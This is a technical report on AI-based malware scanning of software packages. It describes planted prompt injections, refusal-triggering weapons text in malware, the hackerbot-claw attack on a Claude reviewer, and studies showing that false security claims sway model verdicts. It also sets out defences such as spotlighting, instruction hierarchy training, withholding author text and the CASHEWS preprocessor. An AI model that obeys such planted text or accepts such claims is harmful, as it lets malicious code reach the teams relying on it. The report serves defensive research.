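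When ctxsentry's developer ran the scanner on a repository of 3,300 files in production use, it at first reported 733 finds. After the developer adjusted the rules, it reported 5. It still caught all 20 malicious examples in its test collection and flagged none of the 25 harmless ones. The project rejects any change to the scanner that lowers this score, so a perfect result is expected. The collection can confirm that old detections still work, but it can't show how the scanner would do against an attacker who has read the rules.

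Teams usually deal with repeated false alarms by making exceptions. ctxsentry accepts these in a file at the top of the scanned folder or in a comment next to the text in question. That is convenient for a team scanning its own repository, but if the folder is someone else's package, the package's author could write the exceptions. A team that reviews packages should keep its exceptions elsewhere and ignore any that arrive with the update. It should also tie each exception to particular text in a particular file, because exempting a whole AI library would also exempt anything a hijacker later adds to it.

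False alarms do more damage once they spread beyond the team that produced them. Gooding's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives* describes how OSV withdrew 157 false malware reports on 26 May 2026. The packages included FastAPI, a popular framework for building web services in Python. According to daily.dev, many of the others were AI tools or MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools and data. The reports came from Amazon Inspector through an automated channel with no human check, and they spread to other scanners and build systems before OSV withdrew them. Maintainers then had to prove that their packages were clean. The FastAPI report concerned a suspicious dependency, not the result of a text search, but a text search connected to the same channel could do the same harm.

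### How much a find should count

JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) recommends treating an injection attempt as a warning sign, whatever the model concludes. Cohen had examined a Shai-Hulud sample that opened with text designed to make a model refuse the task. Cohen also recommends keeping the checks that don't use AI. The sample's install script would have been reason enough for suspicion, because the package supposedly held only type definitions.

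How strongly text addressed to an AI suggests malware depends on how often honest packages of the same kind also contain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in 1,000 is malicious and that one malicious update in 20 contains such text. A million updates then include 1,000 malicious ones, of which 50 contain the text. If one honest update in 10,000 also contains it, that adds about 100 more, so an update with the text has about a one in three chance of being malicious. That is far above the original one in 1,000 and easily high enough to justify holding the update until a person has looked at it, but not high enough to justify publicly reporting the package as malware.

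For AI libraries, the same find may not make malware any more likely. If one honest update in 20 contains text addressed to an AI, almost 50,000 honest updates match along with the 50 malicious ones, and the chance of malware after a find is still one in 1,000. The person or program handling the find therefore needs more information than the match itself, such as whether the text is new, whether any code uses it, and what it asks for. A chatbot library has an obvious use for a prompt it sends to its own model, but even an AI library has no obvious use for a sentence that vouches for the package's safety and that no code uses.

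A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a package is safe. With the same invented numbers, 950 of the 1,000 malicious updates contain no text addressed to an AI and pass the search. The compromise of axios 1.14.1 needed no such text, because the attack worked on machines that installed the update. A team should not let a clean result cancel a warning from another check, or give it to the model as evidence that the package is safe.

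### Why persuasive prose has no signature

The text in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 asked its reader to forget everything and claimed that the code was legitimate and tested. The request is easy to match, because it makes no sense as a message to a programmer or a computer. The claim is much harder to screen for, because honest developers routinely say the same about their own packages, and a rule that flagged every README describing its package as tested would flag much of npm.

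Suppose the attacker behind shortdate adds a paragraph to the README saying that the library collects diagnostic data to help fix time zone errors. The paragraph addresses nobody, gives no orders and contains no unusual characters. Another library could print the same paragraph truthfully. Whether it is true depends on what the code collects and where it sends the data, so neither a list of patterns nor a classifier trained on a million examples can detect a false version from the wording alone. Comparing versions would show that the paragraph is new, but honest maintainers also document new features.

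ctxsentry's documentation admits that a new paraphrase without any known marker can get past its rules. Better rules will catch some of those paraphrases, because a command to an AI is still a command however the author words it. They won't help with a false description, which contains no command to find. Amazon points out that generative AI now lets attackers produce coherent, well-commented code with convincing documentation, where malicious packages once gave themselves away with broken language and thin documentation. A reviewer will therefore meet claims about a package that look entirely normal and may influence its verdict, and it can only test them against the code.

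## Keeping the author's claims from deciding the verdict

Text in a package can change the verdict if the model follows an instruction in it or accepts a claim in it as true. If the model reports shortdate 2.4.1 as safe because the package contains an instruction to do so, the model has abandoned the operator's task. If it instead accepts the README's false explanation about fixing time zone errors, it is still doing that task, but with false evidence.

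A model that ignores commands in a package can still be misled by the package's claims. Suppose the operator tells the model to treat the whole package as material to examine and never as instructions, and the model follows this rule perfectly. It will ignore any command in the package but still use the README's claims as evidence, because the rule doesn't say which claims are false. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) treats such claims as a separate attack from prompt injection, because they skew the model's judgement without replacing its instructions.

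Most research on these claims tests whether models can find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) rather than malware. A vulnerability may be a single missing check in code otherwise written in good faith, so the error rates don't apply directly to package review.

### Defences against commands

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that a model can tell it apart from instructions. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, attributes the technique to Hines and colleagues. To review shortdate, the program that prepares the model's input would generate a random marker, which the attacker can't have known when publishing the package, and put it before and after each file. The operator would tell the model that everything between the markers is material under review and that it must not follow any instruction in it. A stronger version repeats a mark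 between the words, so that a passage deep inside a long file is still marked as untrusted. This uses more tokens, and the extra characters may make code harder to read.

The marks only help if the model has been trained to follow them. Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank anything in the data that the model processes. Another method, SecAlign, gives the model a task, a document with a planted command, and two answers, one that does the task and one that obeys the command. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. According to Thornton, SecAlign reduced successful injections to about zero without making the model less useful. But this kind of training discourages obeying planted commands, so it doesn't address false descriptions of a package, which give the model no command to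 obey.

*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, recommends that a team's software write untrusted text to a file and tell the model to read it, instead of inserting the text into the prompt. A model trained to give some sources more authority than others can then recognise the text as something it looked up. If the software pastes a pull request title into the operator's prompt, the model may give the title the operator's authority. The engineers also recommend recent models, which resist injection better, though an attacker who can make many attempts may still succeed.

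### The reviewer that refused twice

In late February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw opened two pull requests in ambient-code/platform, a public repository that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reviewer. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the account attacked at least seven repositories over ten days, including Trivy's, where it stole an access token.

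The first pull request replaced the project's CLAUDE.md, an instruction file similar to AGENTS.md. The new file contained instructions for the reviewer to alter the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The instructions in the second pull request were disguised as the project's review guidelines.

The workflow was badly configured. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and it fetched the attacker's copy of the repository before telling Claude to read CLAUDE.md as the project's main instructions. The planted text was therefore presented as the project's own rules, and a model that ranked instructions only by their apparent source might have followed it. Claude refused both times. Its log for the second review shows that it recognised the file as a new version introduced by the pull request, and it posted a warning not to merge. That review took 89 seconds and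 cost $0.39.

The workflow's limits on tools were a second, incomplete barrier. Claude could only read pull requests, list issues and post comments, so it could not have changed or committed a file. But it could have posted the false approval, because commenting was part of its job, and only its refusal prevented that.

The same account also planted instructions in two issues in a Datadog repository, where a Claude workflow assigns incoming reports to teams. Hamsen and colleagues report that both attempts failed. Four refusals are encouraging, but they all involved one company's models and one attacker. The planted instructions, such as to label every open issue, were also conspicuous because they had nothing to do with the task.

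### Telling a model that the code is secure

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how much a claim alone can change a verdict. They used 247 source files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. The vulnerabilities were common types, such as missing checks that let a program read or write outside its allotted memory. Half the fixes changed five lines or fewer, so the vulnerable and fixed versions were often nearly identical.

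Six models each examined all 497 files under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. The task and the answer format stayed the same. One framing was neutral, two suggested weakly or strongly that the code was vulnerable, and two suggested weakly or strongly that it was secure. The strong versions named a specific type of vulnerability and asserted that it was present or absent.

The table compares the neutral framing with the strong claim of security. Detection is the share of vulnerable files the model flagged, and false alarms are the share of repaired files it flagged.

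| Model | Detection, neutral | Detection, "secure" | False alarms, neutral | False alarms, "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

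GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 changed least, and its drop in detection was not statistically significant. The weak claim of security lowered detection substantially in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but by less than two percentage points in the other four models.

Under neutral wording, the models were worse at identifying vulnerabilities than their detection rates suggest. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2 percent of vulnerable files and 96.8 percent of repaired ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. When the researchers checked 240 of the apparent false alarms by hand, a quarter pointed to a real but unrelated bug. But depending on the model, between 46 and 71 percent of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts under neutral wording gave a reason other than the actual vulnerability.

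The claim that the code was secure removed more false alarms than correct detections in every model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between detection and false alarm rates widened from 1.7 to 20.6 points, possibly because the claim named a type of vulnerability, which told the model what to look for. The wider gap doesn't help a team whose reviewer now misses a quarter of the vulnerable files instead of 3 percent. But these results mean that a team can't judge a reviewer's resistance to such claims from its detection rate alone, because a model that flags nearly everything will seem hard to persuade.

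None of the six models is current any more, and the newer ones in the experiment were generally less affected by the claim. The researchers also put the claim in the prompt, which a package's author doesn't control. The experiment therefore measures how readily models accept a claim, and an attacker would have to get the same effect from text in the update.

### Which claims models accept

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with claims about who wrote the code, what was at stake in the review and whether the code had passed an earlier check. The claims affected all eight models. Averaged across models, the relative difference in detection between reassuring and alarming versions ranged from 18 to 33 percent, depending on the type of claim. Across all conditions, each extra point of detection came with 0.99 extra points of false alarms.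 The claims changed how willing the models were to call code vulnerable but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Certain claims had the opposite effect on some models. GPT-5.2, for example, found slightly more vulnerabilities when told that a security expert had written the code.

The researchers then added reassuring claims, but no instructions, to simulated pull request metadata that a contributor could write. Llama 3.3 cleared 97 percent of the vulnerabilities it had previously caught, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cleared 16 percent. The researchers assumed that the contributor could forge the commit author's name, which not every project allows.

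Models also check some claims more carefully than others. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models short functions along with notes from a code analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing check existed, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The model could disprove either kind by reading the function. To separate the effect of a note's falsehood from the effect of having a note at all, the researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same operations:

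A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. When A is positive, false assurances shift verdicts towards what they claim more than false alarms do. Across seven models that the researchers had not used before, A averaged 0.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

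The results for one model, deepseek-chat, suggest why. False assurances cut its detection of vulnerable functions from 75 to 64 percent. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67 to 79 percent, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. An attacker who wants unsafe code approved needs to use false assurances, which models are less likely to check.

### Claims that fail

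An author's blunt claims often fail to sway an AI reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues took 33 vulnerabilities that open-source projects had already fixed and prepared pull requests that undid the fixes. They submitted these to private copies of two kinds of reviewer that the projects used, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the commercial service CodeRabbit. When the descriptions were neutral, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three misses to a bug in the service.

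The researchers then added fixed phrases that claimed authority, asserted that the change was correct or misdescribed its purpose. They tried every combination on every vulnerability, for a total of 264 tests. Only one vulnerability that a reviewer had rejected with neutral text was then approved, and the reviewer rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews. Some phrases made the reviewers more suspicious. In one case, Claude Code wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". It also rejected a change it had approved with neutral text, because the new description contradicted the code. When the researchers instead refined their persuasion over repeated attempts, they won approval for 32 of the 33 changes.

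Thornton found similar resistance to comments planted in the code. Eight models reviewed 100 short programs that each contained one vulnerability, with and without comments claiming that someone had already audited the code or that another system made it safe. Detection rates changed by no more than about five points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, tested on 30 of the programs, worked no better.

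These findings seem to conflict with those of Shahriar and colleagues. Both studies tested Llama 3.3, but in Thornton's, planted comments lowered its detection by only one point. The test material may explain much of the difference. Thornton wrote the programs for the study, most of them 15 to 60 lines long, and confirmed that ordinary analysis tools could find every vulnerability. Shahriar and colleagues used vulnerabilities from real projects and put the claims in the metadata around the code. They also found that claims generally had less effect on vulnerabilities with obvious signs than on those that require following values through a program. Thornton also did not measure false alarms, so a model inclined to flag everything would have looked resistant.

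If the same pattern holds for malware, attackers should find it hard to use a comment to excuse a package that openly sends environment variables to an unknown address, but easier to excuse one that collects data for a plausible purpose. None of these studies tested that.

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) comes closer to package review because it used scripts the company had confirmed as malicious or abusive. In March 2026, researchers at Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, found a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. They inserted similar comments into 100 bad scripts, mostly for phishing or disguising internet traffic, and ran seven models on them.

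With 20 such comments per script, the three most capable models detected as many scripts as before or slightly more. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90 to 67 percent, while another's rose from 65 to 75 percent. At 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they had without any, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious.

The report also says that average detection fell from 67 to 53 percent when comments made up less than 1 percent of a file. File size probably explains much of this drop, so it doesn't show that a few comments are especially persuasive. Comments make up such a small share mainly in very large files, and the models caught only 18 percent of scripts over three megabytes even without added comments. When Cloudflare compared files of similar size, adding 20 comments changed detection by between −7 and +5 points.

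### Withholding what the author wrote

A team can keep many of the author's claims from reaching the model by having a program filter the update before review. The program separates the code changes from the pull request's title, description and commit messages, removes the comments from the code, and gives the model what is left. Removing the comments also shortens files that are too long to review.

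Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the pull requests that had won approval through refined persuasion. The table shows how many changes each reviewer failed to reject as the researchers withheld more text.

| Text withheld | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments | 1 | 4 |
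| Description, commit message and comments | 1 | 3 |

Withholding the description alone exposed 16 of the 32 approved changes. Withholding the commit message and comments as well exposed another 12. The remaining four, which had also passed with neutral text, stayed undetected. CodeRabbit needed all three withheld because either the commit message or the comments could be enough to mislead it.

The result is strong, but the attackers in this test wrote their text for a reviewer that would see all of it. An attacker who knows that a team withholds descriptions and comments can still choose the variable names and strings. Cloudflare suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones such as "variable1", but that leaves the strings. The team also has to decide whether to withhold the package's README, which has the same author as the comments. A reviewer that can open files will find it unless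 the program removes it too.

Withholding the author's explanation can lead a reviewer to block an honest update, because the explanation is often the quickest way to learn what a change is for. Suppose an error-reporting library starts sending part of its users' settings to its maker's server. The maker may explain in the release notes that it needs the settings to diagnose crashes. Without that explanation, the reviewer may mistake the code for theft. The study included no honest changes, so it couldn't measure how often this would happen.

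Hiding a change's description from the reviewer also keeps it from noticing when the description doesn't match the code, which is a useful sign of deception. In the tests with fixed phrases, Claude Code caught some changes because of such mismatches.

Thornton advises against removing comments, arguing that weaker models need them. The main evidence is that DeepSeek Chat's detection rate was 93 percent on code with deceptive comments and 89 percent after the comments were removed. But it also scored 89 percent on code that never had any, and Thornton's own test found no significant difference between that score and the 93 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored three to four points higher after removal. The stronger argument for keeping the author's text is that honest updates need it, but Thornton did not test honest code.

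A team can keep most of the benefit of both approaches by reviewing each update twice. The first review covers only the code, with the author's explanations removed, and the second covers everything. The update passes only if both reviews clear it, so the author's explanations can prompt a new warning but can't cancel one from the first review. Together, the two reviews catch at least as many malicious updates as the first would alone. Thornton tried this with comments and reached 96.1 percent detection, compared with 92 to 94 percent for the four models in a single review that included the deceptive comments.

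The second review requires another model call and leads to more false alarms, because either review can stop an honest update. When that happens, a person can read the author's explanation and decide whether it accounts for the warning. For shortdate, the model might find in the first review that the library reads environment variables and sends them to an outside server. The person would see that finding together with the README's story about time zones, which the model would not have read before examining the library.

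### Telling the model to distrust, or making it check

Adding a warning to the operator's instructions is easier than withholding text, but its effect varies by model. Shahriar and colleagues told models that the person submitting the code might have written the surrounding text to mislead them. The share of caught vulnerabilities that the attack could hide fell from 33 to 9 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 45 to 6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell only from 93 to 88 percent for Llama 4, and rose from 16 to 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Thornton's tests, an instruction to treat all comments as untrusted cut the number of detections lost to deceptive comments from 14 to 4. A team that adds such a warning should test it on the model it uses, and again when the model changes.

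Liu and Gao also found that instructions were unreliable. The most effective wording on their first set of functions presented assurances as claims to verify. It raised accuracy by 18 points on that set but failed on a new one. Moving the check into a separate step worked better. The program sent each note to the model in its own call and asked whether the code supported it. In the final review, the program showed the model which notes the code had refuted. On functions the researchers had not used before, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, without lowering it when the notes were true. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

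The same method could work on a package's documentation, though the study tested only notes from an analysis program. For shortdate, the program would extract the claim that the library collects diagnostic data to fix time zone errors. It would then use a separate call to the model to check what data the code reads and where it sends it. If the code reads every environment variable, including passwords, the claim fails, because fixing time zone errors doesn't require passwords. The method can't settle claims about things outside the package. If the code sends only the time zone and the library's version number, the model can confirm that, but it can't tell from the code who runs the receiving server.

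## Handling files the reviewer refuses or cannot finish

A team can easily make the mistake of treating a missing verdict as a pass, which lets a malicious update through even though the model never called it safe. Suppose the team's program sends each file of shortdate 2.4.1 to a model and blocks the update only if the model reports malware. If the model declines to analyse the file that collects credentials, the program receives no report of malware and lets the update through. The program should approve the update only if the model finished analysing every file and found no malware. Both checks give the same result whenever the model returns a verdict, so a team that tests its reviewer only on ordinary packages won't notice the difference.

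The mistake can also hide in how a program combines results. The reviewer that Nguyen and colleagues built goes by the highest score of any slice. If a similar program ignored slices that received no score, an attacker could stop the model from scoring the incriminating ones instead of having to lower their scores. A program that expects n scores therefore needs three possible results:

- malicious, if any score that arrived is at least 0.8
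- clear, if all n scores arrived and all are below 0.8
- incomplete, in every other case.

Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, a security company's history of the worm and its successors, recommends that if a scanner refuses to analyse a file, it should escalate the file and never clear it. The same rule makes sense for files the reviewer can't finish, because an attacker can cause either problem.

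### Malware written to trigger a refusal

In June 2026, security companies found malware that seemed designed to make AI reviewers refuse it. It belonged to a wave called Hades, which grew out of the Shai-Hulud and Miasma campaigns. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious wheels, the files in which Python packages usually ship, across 19 packages on PyPI. Socket, which scans packages for malware, soon added 23 more in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*. These included hijacked versions of real research tools and lookalikes such as "rsquests", which imitates the popular library requests.

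The first Hades packages installed a file that Python runs every time it starts. That file tried to download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and use it to run the main payload, which searched for passwords, access tokens and keys. The payload began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and content that AI providers prohibit. According to SC Media, the comment was about producing biological and nuclear weapons.

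The npm sample that Cohen examined for JFrog also contained text about weapons, with no request for a clean verdict. A safety filter that examines the whole input will find the text anywhere in the file, so its position at the top matters less than one might expect, as Cohen explains. But an agent that reads the file piece by piece may stop at the first few lines, before it has seen any of the real code.

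The companies describe the Hades text differently. Zscaler quotes another security company, StepSecurity, as saying that the text instructed the model to ignore the obfuscated code and report the package as verified and clean. Socket says it was meant to cause refusals or confusion. They may be describing different versions, since Zscaler lists two variants of the payload file, or one comment may have served both purposes. None of the companies names a scanner that let a Hades package through because of the text, and Socket says that pattern rules, deobfuscation and other methods that don't rely on a language model still worked.

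The malware family was still active in the autumn. *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem* (Pandya, 2026) describes a package for the programming language Ruby that runs a credential-stealing worm during installation and tampers with AI coding tools.

### Why a capable model may return nothing

Cohen gave the npm sample to several models in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots, through an API (the interface that other programs use), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local machine. The table shows the results.

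| Model and access | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every setup tested | blocked |
| Gemini, through the API | blocked |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | found the malware |
| ChatGPT | found the malware |
| DeepSeek | found the malware |
| Qwen, run locally | found the malware |

ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen pointed out both the planted text and the obfuscated payload. The Gemini chatbot correctly analysed a file that the Gemini API blocked, so access to a capable model doesn't guarantee that a file will be reviewed.

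Cohen attributes the blocked analyses to safety filters, which are separate from the model and check its input and output. If either appears to fall into a prohibited category, the filter stops the reply and replaces it with a refusal. The model cannot add an explanation that the weapons text is part of a malware sample. In some blocked cases, Cohen could watch the reply form, and the model had already identified the suspicious code and the planted text when the filter erased the analysis.

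The model itself can also refuse, because its training has made it likely to turn down certain requests. Clearer instructions may help in that case, since the model can take into account that the operator wants a malware analysis. They are less likely to help with a filter that reacts to prohibited text regardless of why it is there. Cohen recommends marking the file as data, which is still worth doing against planted commands, but a filter that examines the entire input will also examine the marked text.

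Vendors can't easily remove this weakness, because if a filter ignored prohibited material in code comments, anyone could get around it by putting a request in a comment. Vendors can still adjust their filters, and Cohen expected the results to change as they did. The table describes particular products as they were in June 2026, so it is a poor guide to which of them would block the same file now. It also covers only one file. A team should test the exact model and access route that its reviewer uses, and repeat the test when either changes.

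Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that a user who asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the malware got a message saying that the chat had paused. A person can tell from that message that the analysis failed, but an automated pipeline detects only the failures it was programmed to detect. A refusal can arrive as an error code, an empty reply or a polite paragraph, so searching replies for typical refusal phrases will miss some refusals. It is safer to accept only a valid verdict and treat everything else as incomplete.

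Removing comments after the search for planted text but before the review would have kept the Hades text from reaching the model or the filter. Removing comments won't prevent every refusal, because an attacker can also put prohibited material in a string.

A team can also send a refused file to another model. Qwen's result suggests that an open model running on the team's own machines, with no vendor's filter in front of it, is a reasonable choice. If the second model finds malware, the team knows why to reject the file. If it calls the file safe, the team still has to find out why the first review failed. Some legitimate packages can cause refusals, such as a content-moderation library with lists of abusive phrases or a package of laboratory data on dangerous chemicals, but a date library has no legitimate reason to contain such material.

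### Files that don't fit

A large file can keep the reviewer from reaching a verdict even if it contains no text addressed to an AI. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues put typical context windows at 200,000 to 1,000,000 tokens and roughly estimate 250,000 tokens per megabyte of code, so the smallest of these windows holds less than one megabyte. Obfuscated code usually needs more tokens for the same number of characters, so less of it fits.

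On 4 June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package then downloaded more than 100,000 times a week. Their payload was in a 4.5-megabyte file that contained an array of more than 1.3 million integers. Even at one token per integer, the array would not have fitted into a context window of a million tokens.

A scanner can skip a file that exceeds the model's input limit, cut it off at the limit, or split it across several requests. Skipping the file leaves an obvious gap if the scanner records it. Cutting it off is more dangerous, because the model may return an ordinary-looking verdict on the part it received, with no sign that the rest exists. Splitting lets the model read everything, but it costs more and may separate the code that collects credentials from the code that sends them, so that neither part looks suspicious alone. Because the model may not notice missing code, the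 scanner should count the tokens before it sends a file and record what it left out.

Size alone is weak evidence of malice. Many JavaScript developers use a bundler, a tool that combines a project's code and its dependencies into one or a few files. The bundled output can be several megabytes, and the package's own code may be a small part of it. An attacker who hijacks a package that normally ships such a file can add a few lines without noticeably changing its size.

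The models in Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), the study of notices to AI reviewers, detected nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 percent of those over three megabytes. Cloudflare says that some of the malicious code may have been outside the context window, and that harmless code may have drawn the model's attention away from malicious code inside it.

The experiment doesn't separate these explanations well for the largest files. The models' limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes, so none could have received a complete script of more than three megabytes. The researchers shortened 47 scripts to make them fit, and some of the missed malware may have been in the parts they removed. Cloudflare also reports that models overlooked malicious code surrounded by thousands of harmless lines, so a larger context window would probably not solve the whole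 problem.

Attackers have combined very long files with text meant to trigger refusals. A research notice shown across Socket's website, including on unrelated package listings such as *cy-npm-test*, describes a new npm package that used prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safety filters, obfuscated code and a flood of text to fill the context window. Socket says the package "tests" AI malware scanners, which does not establish that any of them failed. Each method can prevent a verdict on its own, so a defender who solves only the refusal problem may still have a file that is too long to read.

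A reviewer can also read every source file and still miss the malicious code. In some of the later Hades packages, Socket found the code that launched the payload inside a compiled extension, which contains machine code instead of readable Python. Such extensions are common in scientific packages because they run faster. The Python files looked normal, so a reviewer that read only those could have returned a confident verdict without examining the whole package.

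Another package, langchain-core-mcp, contained code that searched the computer for the payload but did not include the payload. Socket thinks the attackers may have forgotten to add it or meant another package to supply it. A reviewer can't analyse a missing file, but it can report that the package tries to find and run it. Socket's scanner flagged this behaviour.

### Shortening a file without losing the malware

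CASHEWS, the preprocessor built by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, rewrites JavaScript files so that a model can read more of the relevant code. It first tries to undo obfuscation by converting the file into a tree that represents the code's structure, looking for known disguises and replacing those it can undo with plain code. One disguise often hides another, so it repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. It can recover some hidden text only by running part of the package's own code, which it does in a sandbox with strict time and memory limits.

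CASHEWS then divides the file into units, using the markers that bundlers usually leave between the modules they combine. It also extracts any JavaScript it finds stored as text. One file in the study contained 2,840 modules. If a scanner has already reviewed an identical module in another package, it can reuse that verdict instead of analyzing the module again.

CASHEWS next removes code that appears irrelevant. It drops functions that nothing else in the program can reach. It then finds sensitive operations, such as running a command or sending data over the network, and works backwards to keep the statements that may affect them, along with those that affect what the file makes available to other programs. If it finds no sensitive operation, or the code is too complex to trace, it leaves the code unchanged. It therefore skipped this step for about 73 percent of the large files in the study.

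Finally, CASHEWS shortens long names and values. It keeps only a few items at each end of a long list and notes how many are missing. It keeps the first 48 and last 8 characters of a long web address, because the destination may be evidence. Shortening would reduce the huge array in ai-sdk-ollama to a few integers. The researchers say that this alone would be enough for a model to flag the file, because the obfuscation would be visible. The model would still need the decoded code to explain what the malware does.

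The steps vary in how much they remove. Among the files that shortening changed, a typical file shrank by 19 percent, and a tenth shrank by at least 76 percent. Decoding removed almost nothing from a typical file, but it could change a model's assessment. Before decoding, one model described a malicious file as "likely a legitimate commercial library for Google Ads". After decoding, it reported that the code sent system information and licence credentials to a suspicious address.

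### What the preprocessor improved

The researchers tested CASHEWS on 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens each, of which 166 were malicious. They used three models in two kinds of scanner. A single-prompt scanner prompts the model once for a score. A multi-stage scanner prompts the model for a first verdict, then for a critique of that verdict, and then selects the best report. If a file was still too long after preprocessing, a fallback sent the model only the three units with the most sensitive operations and sources of sensitive data.

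The table compares the original files with the processed ones, including the fallback. The cost is the total cost of model tokens for all 512 files.

| Scanner and model | Coverage | False negative rate | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-5 nano | 69.5% → 100% | 36.7% → 21.1% | $1.63 → $2.50 |
| Single prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% → 100% | 34.9% → 19.3% | $6.26 → $12.07 |
| Single prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% → 100% | 34.3% → 15.7% | $4.67 → $9.34 |
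| Multi-stage, GPT-5 nano | 69.1% → 98.8% | 30.1% → 16.3% | $8.84 → $12.26 |
| Multi-stage, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.7% → 99.4% | 28.3% → 20.5% | $50.37 → $51.46 |
| Multi-stage, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1% → 100% | 40.4% → 22.3% | $14.97 → $21.43 |

Coverage rose from 69.1–85.7 percent to 98.8–100 percent. The false negative rate fell most for DeepSeek V4 Flash with a single prompt, by 18.6 percentage points, which reduced the number of missed malicious files from 57 to 26.

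The coverage figures overstate how much the model reviewed, because the study counts a file as covered even when the fallback sends only three units from a bundle of hundreds. Without the fallback, coverage reached only 78.5 percent in five of the six settings and 92 percent in the other. Some of the misses that remained with the fallback occurred because the malicious unit ranked fourth or lower and was not sent. A team can safely act on a warning from the fallback but should record a clean result as partial coverage.

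The false negative rates also depend on what happens to unread files. The researchers counted every file that a scanner couldn't process as harmless, because npm is too large for people to check all such files by hand. This is realistic for a registry-wide scanner that reports only what it finds. A team that holds unread files would have fewer false negatives even without CASHEWS, and the tool would mainly shorten its queue. With a single prompt to DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 155 of the 512 original files were too long to read. Preprocessing reduced that to about 110, and the fallback could then find some of the malware among those before a person looked at them.

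A company that scans the whole of npm can't have a person read every oversized file, but it can label those files "not analysed" instead of "clean", so that the teams installing them know the files need another check. A single team has far fewer updates and can hold the ones that contain unanalysed files.

The researchers report that CASHEWS lowers the cost of analysing large files by 34.6 percent, including the cost of preprocessing, because it sends less text for each file. But in the full test with the fallback, the total token cost rose in all six settings because the models now read files that the scanners had skipped. The totals ranged from about half a cent to about 10 cents per file, which is still much cheaper than a person's time. Preprocessing took a median of 30 seconds per file and about three minutes for files above 250,000 tokens.

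CASHEWS isn't suitable for every file. When the researchers applied it to all 4,884 files in their collection, most of them small, the false negative rate rose in several settings. For the multi-stage scanner with GPT-5 nano, it rose from 10.5 to 14.1 percent with the fallback. A team would do better to preprocess only files that are too long, or to review both the original and preprocessed versions when it has the resources.

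An attacker who knows how CASHEWS works may be able to make it remove the wrong code. The researchers acknowledge that someone could hide malware from the step that traces sensitive operations, or in a value that CASHEWS shortens. An attacker could also write a file that uses as much computing time as possible. To limit this, CASHEWS sets a maximum for each step and leaves the code unchanged when it reaches that maximum, so the file may still be too long. CASHEWS also handles only JavaScript, so it would not have helped with the compiled extensions in Hades.

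CASHEWS removes comments and shortens long strings. It would therefore remove a comment like the one in Hades and probably prevent the refusal that the comment was meant to cause. In one example in the paper, it cuts most of an instruction aimed at a model out of a string. Instructions in shorter strings would survive, because CASHEWS changes only strings above a certain length. The study did not compare files with and without injected text, so it does not show how often preprocessing prevents a refusal or a false verdict.

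All four researchers are affiliated with Socket, and one also works at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Socket funded the study, its staff labelled the packages, and the multi-stage scanner is based on its commercial product. The company has an interest in a good result, so an outside test would make the findings more convincing. However, the paper does report settings in which the tool made detection worse, and its basic finding that scanners skip large files agrees with Cloudflare's.

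### Where an unfinished review goes next

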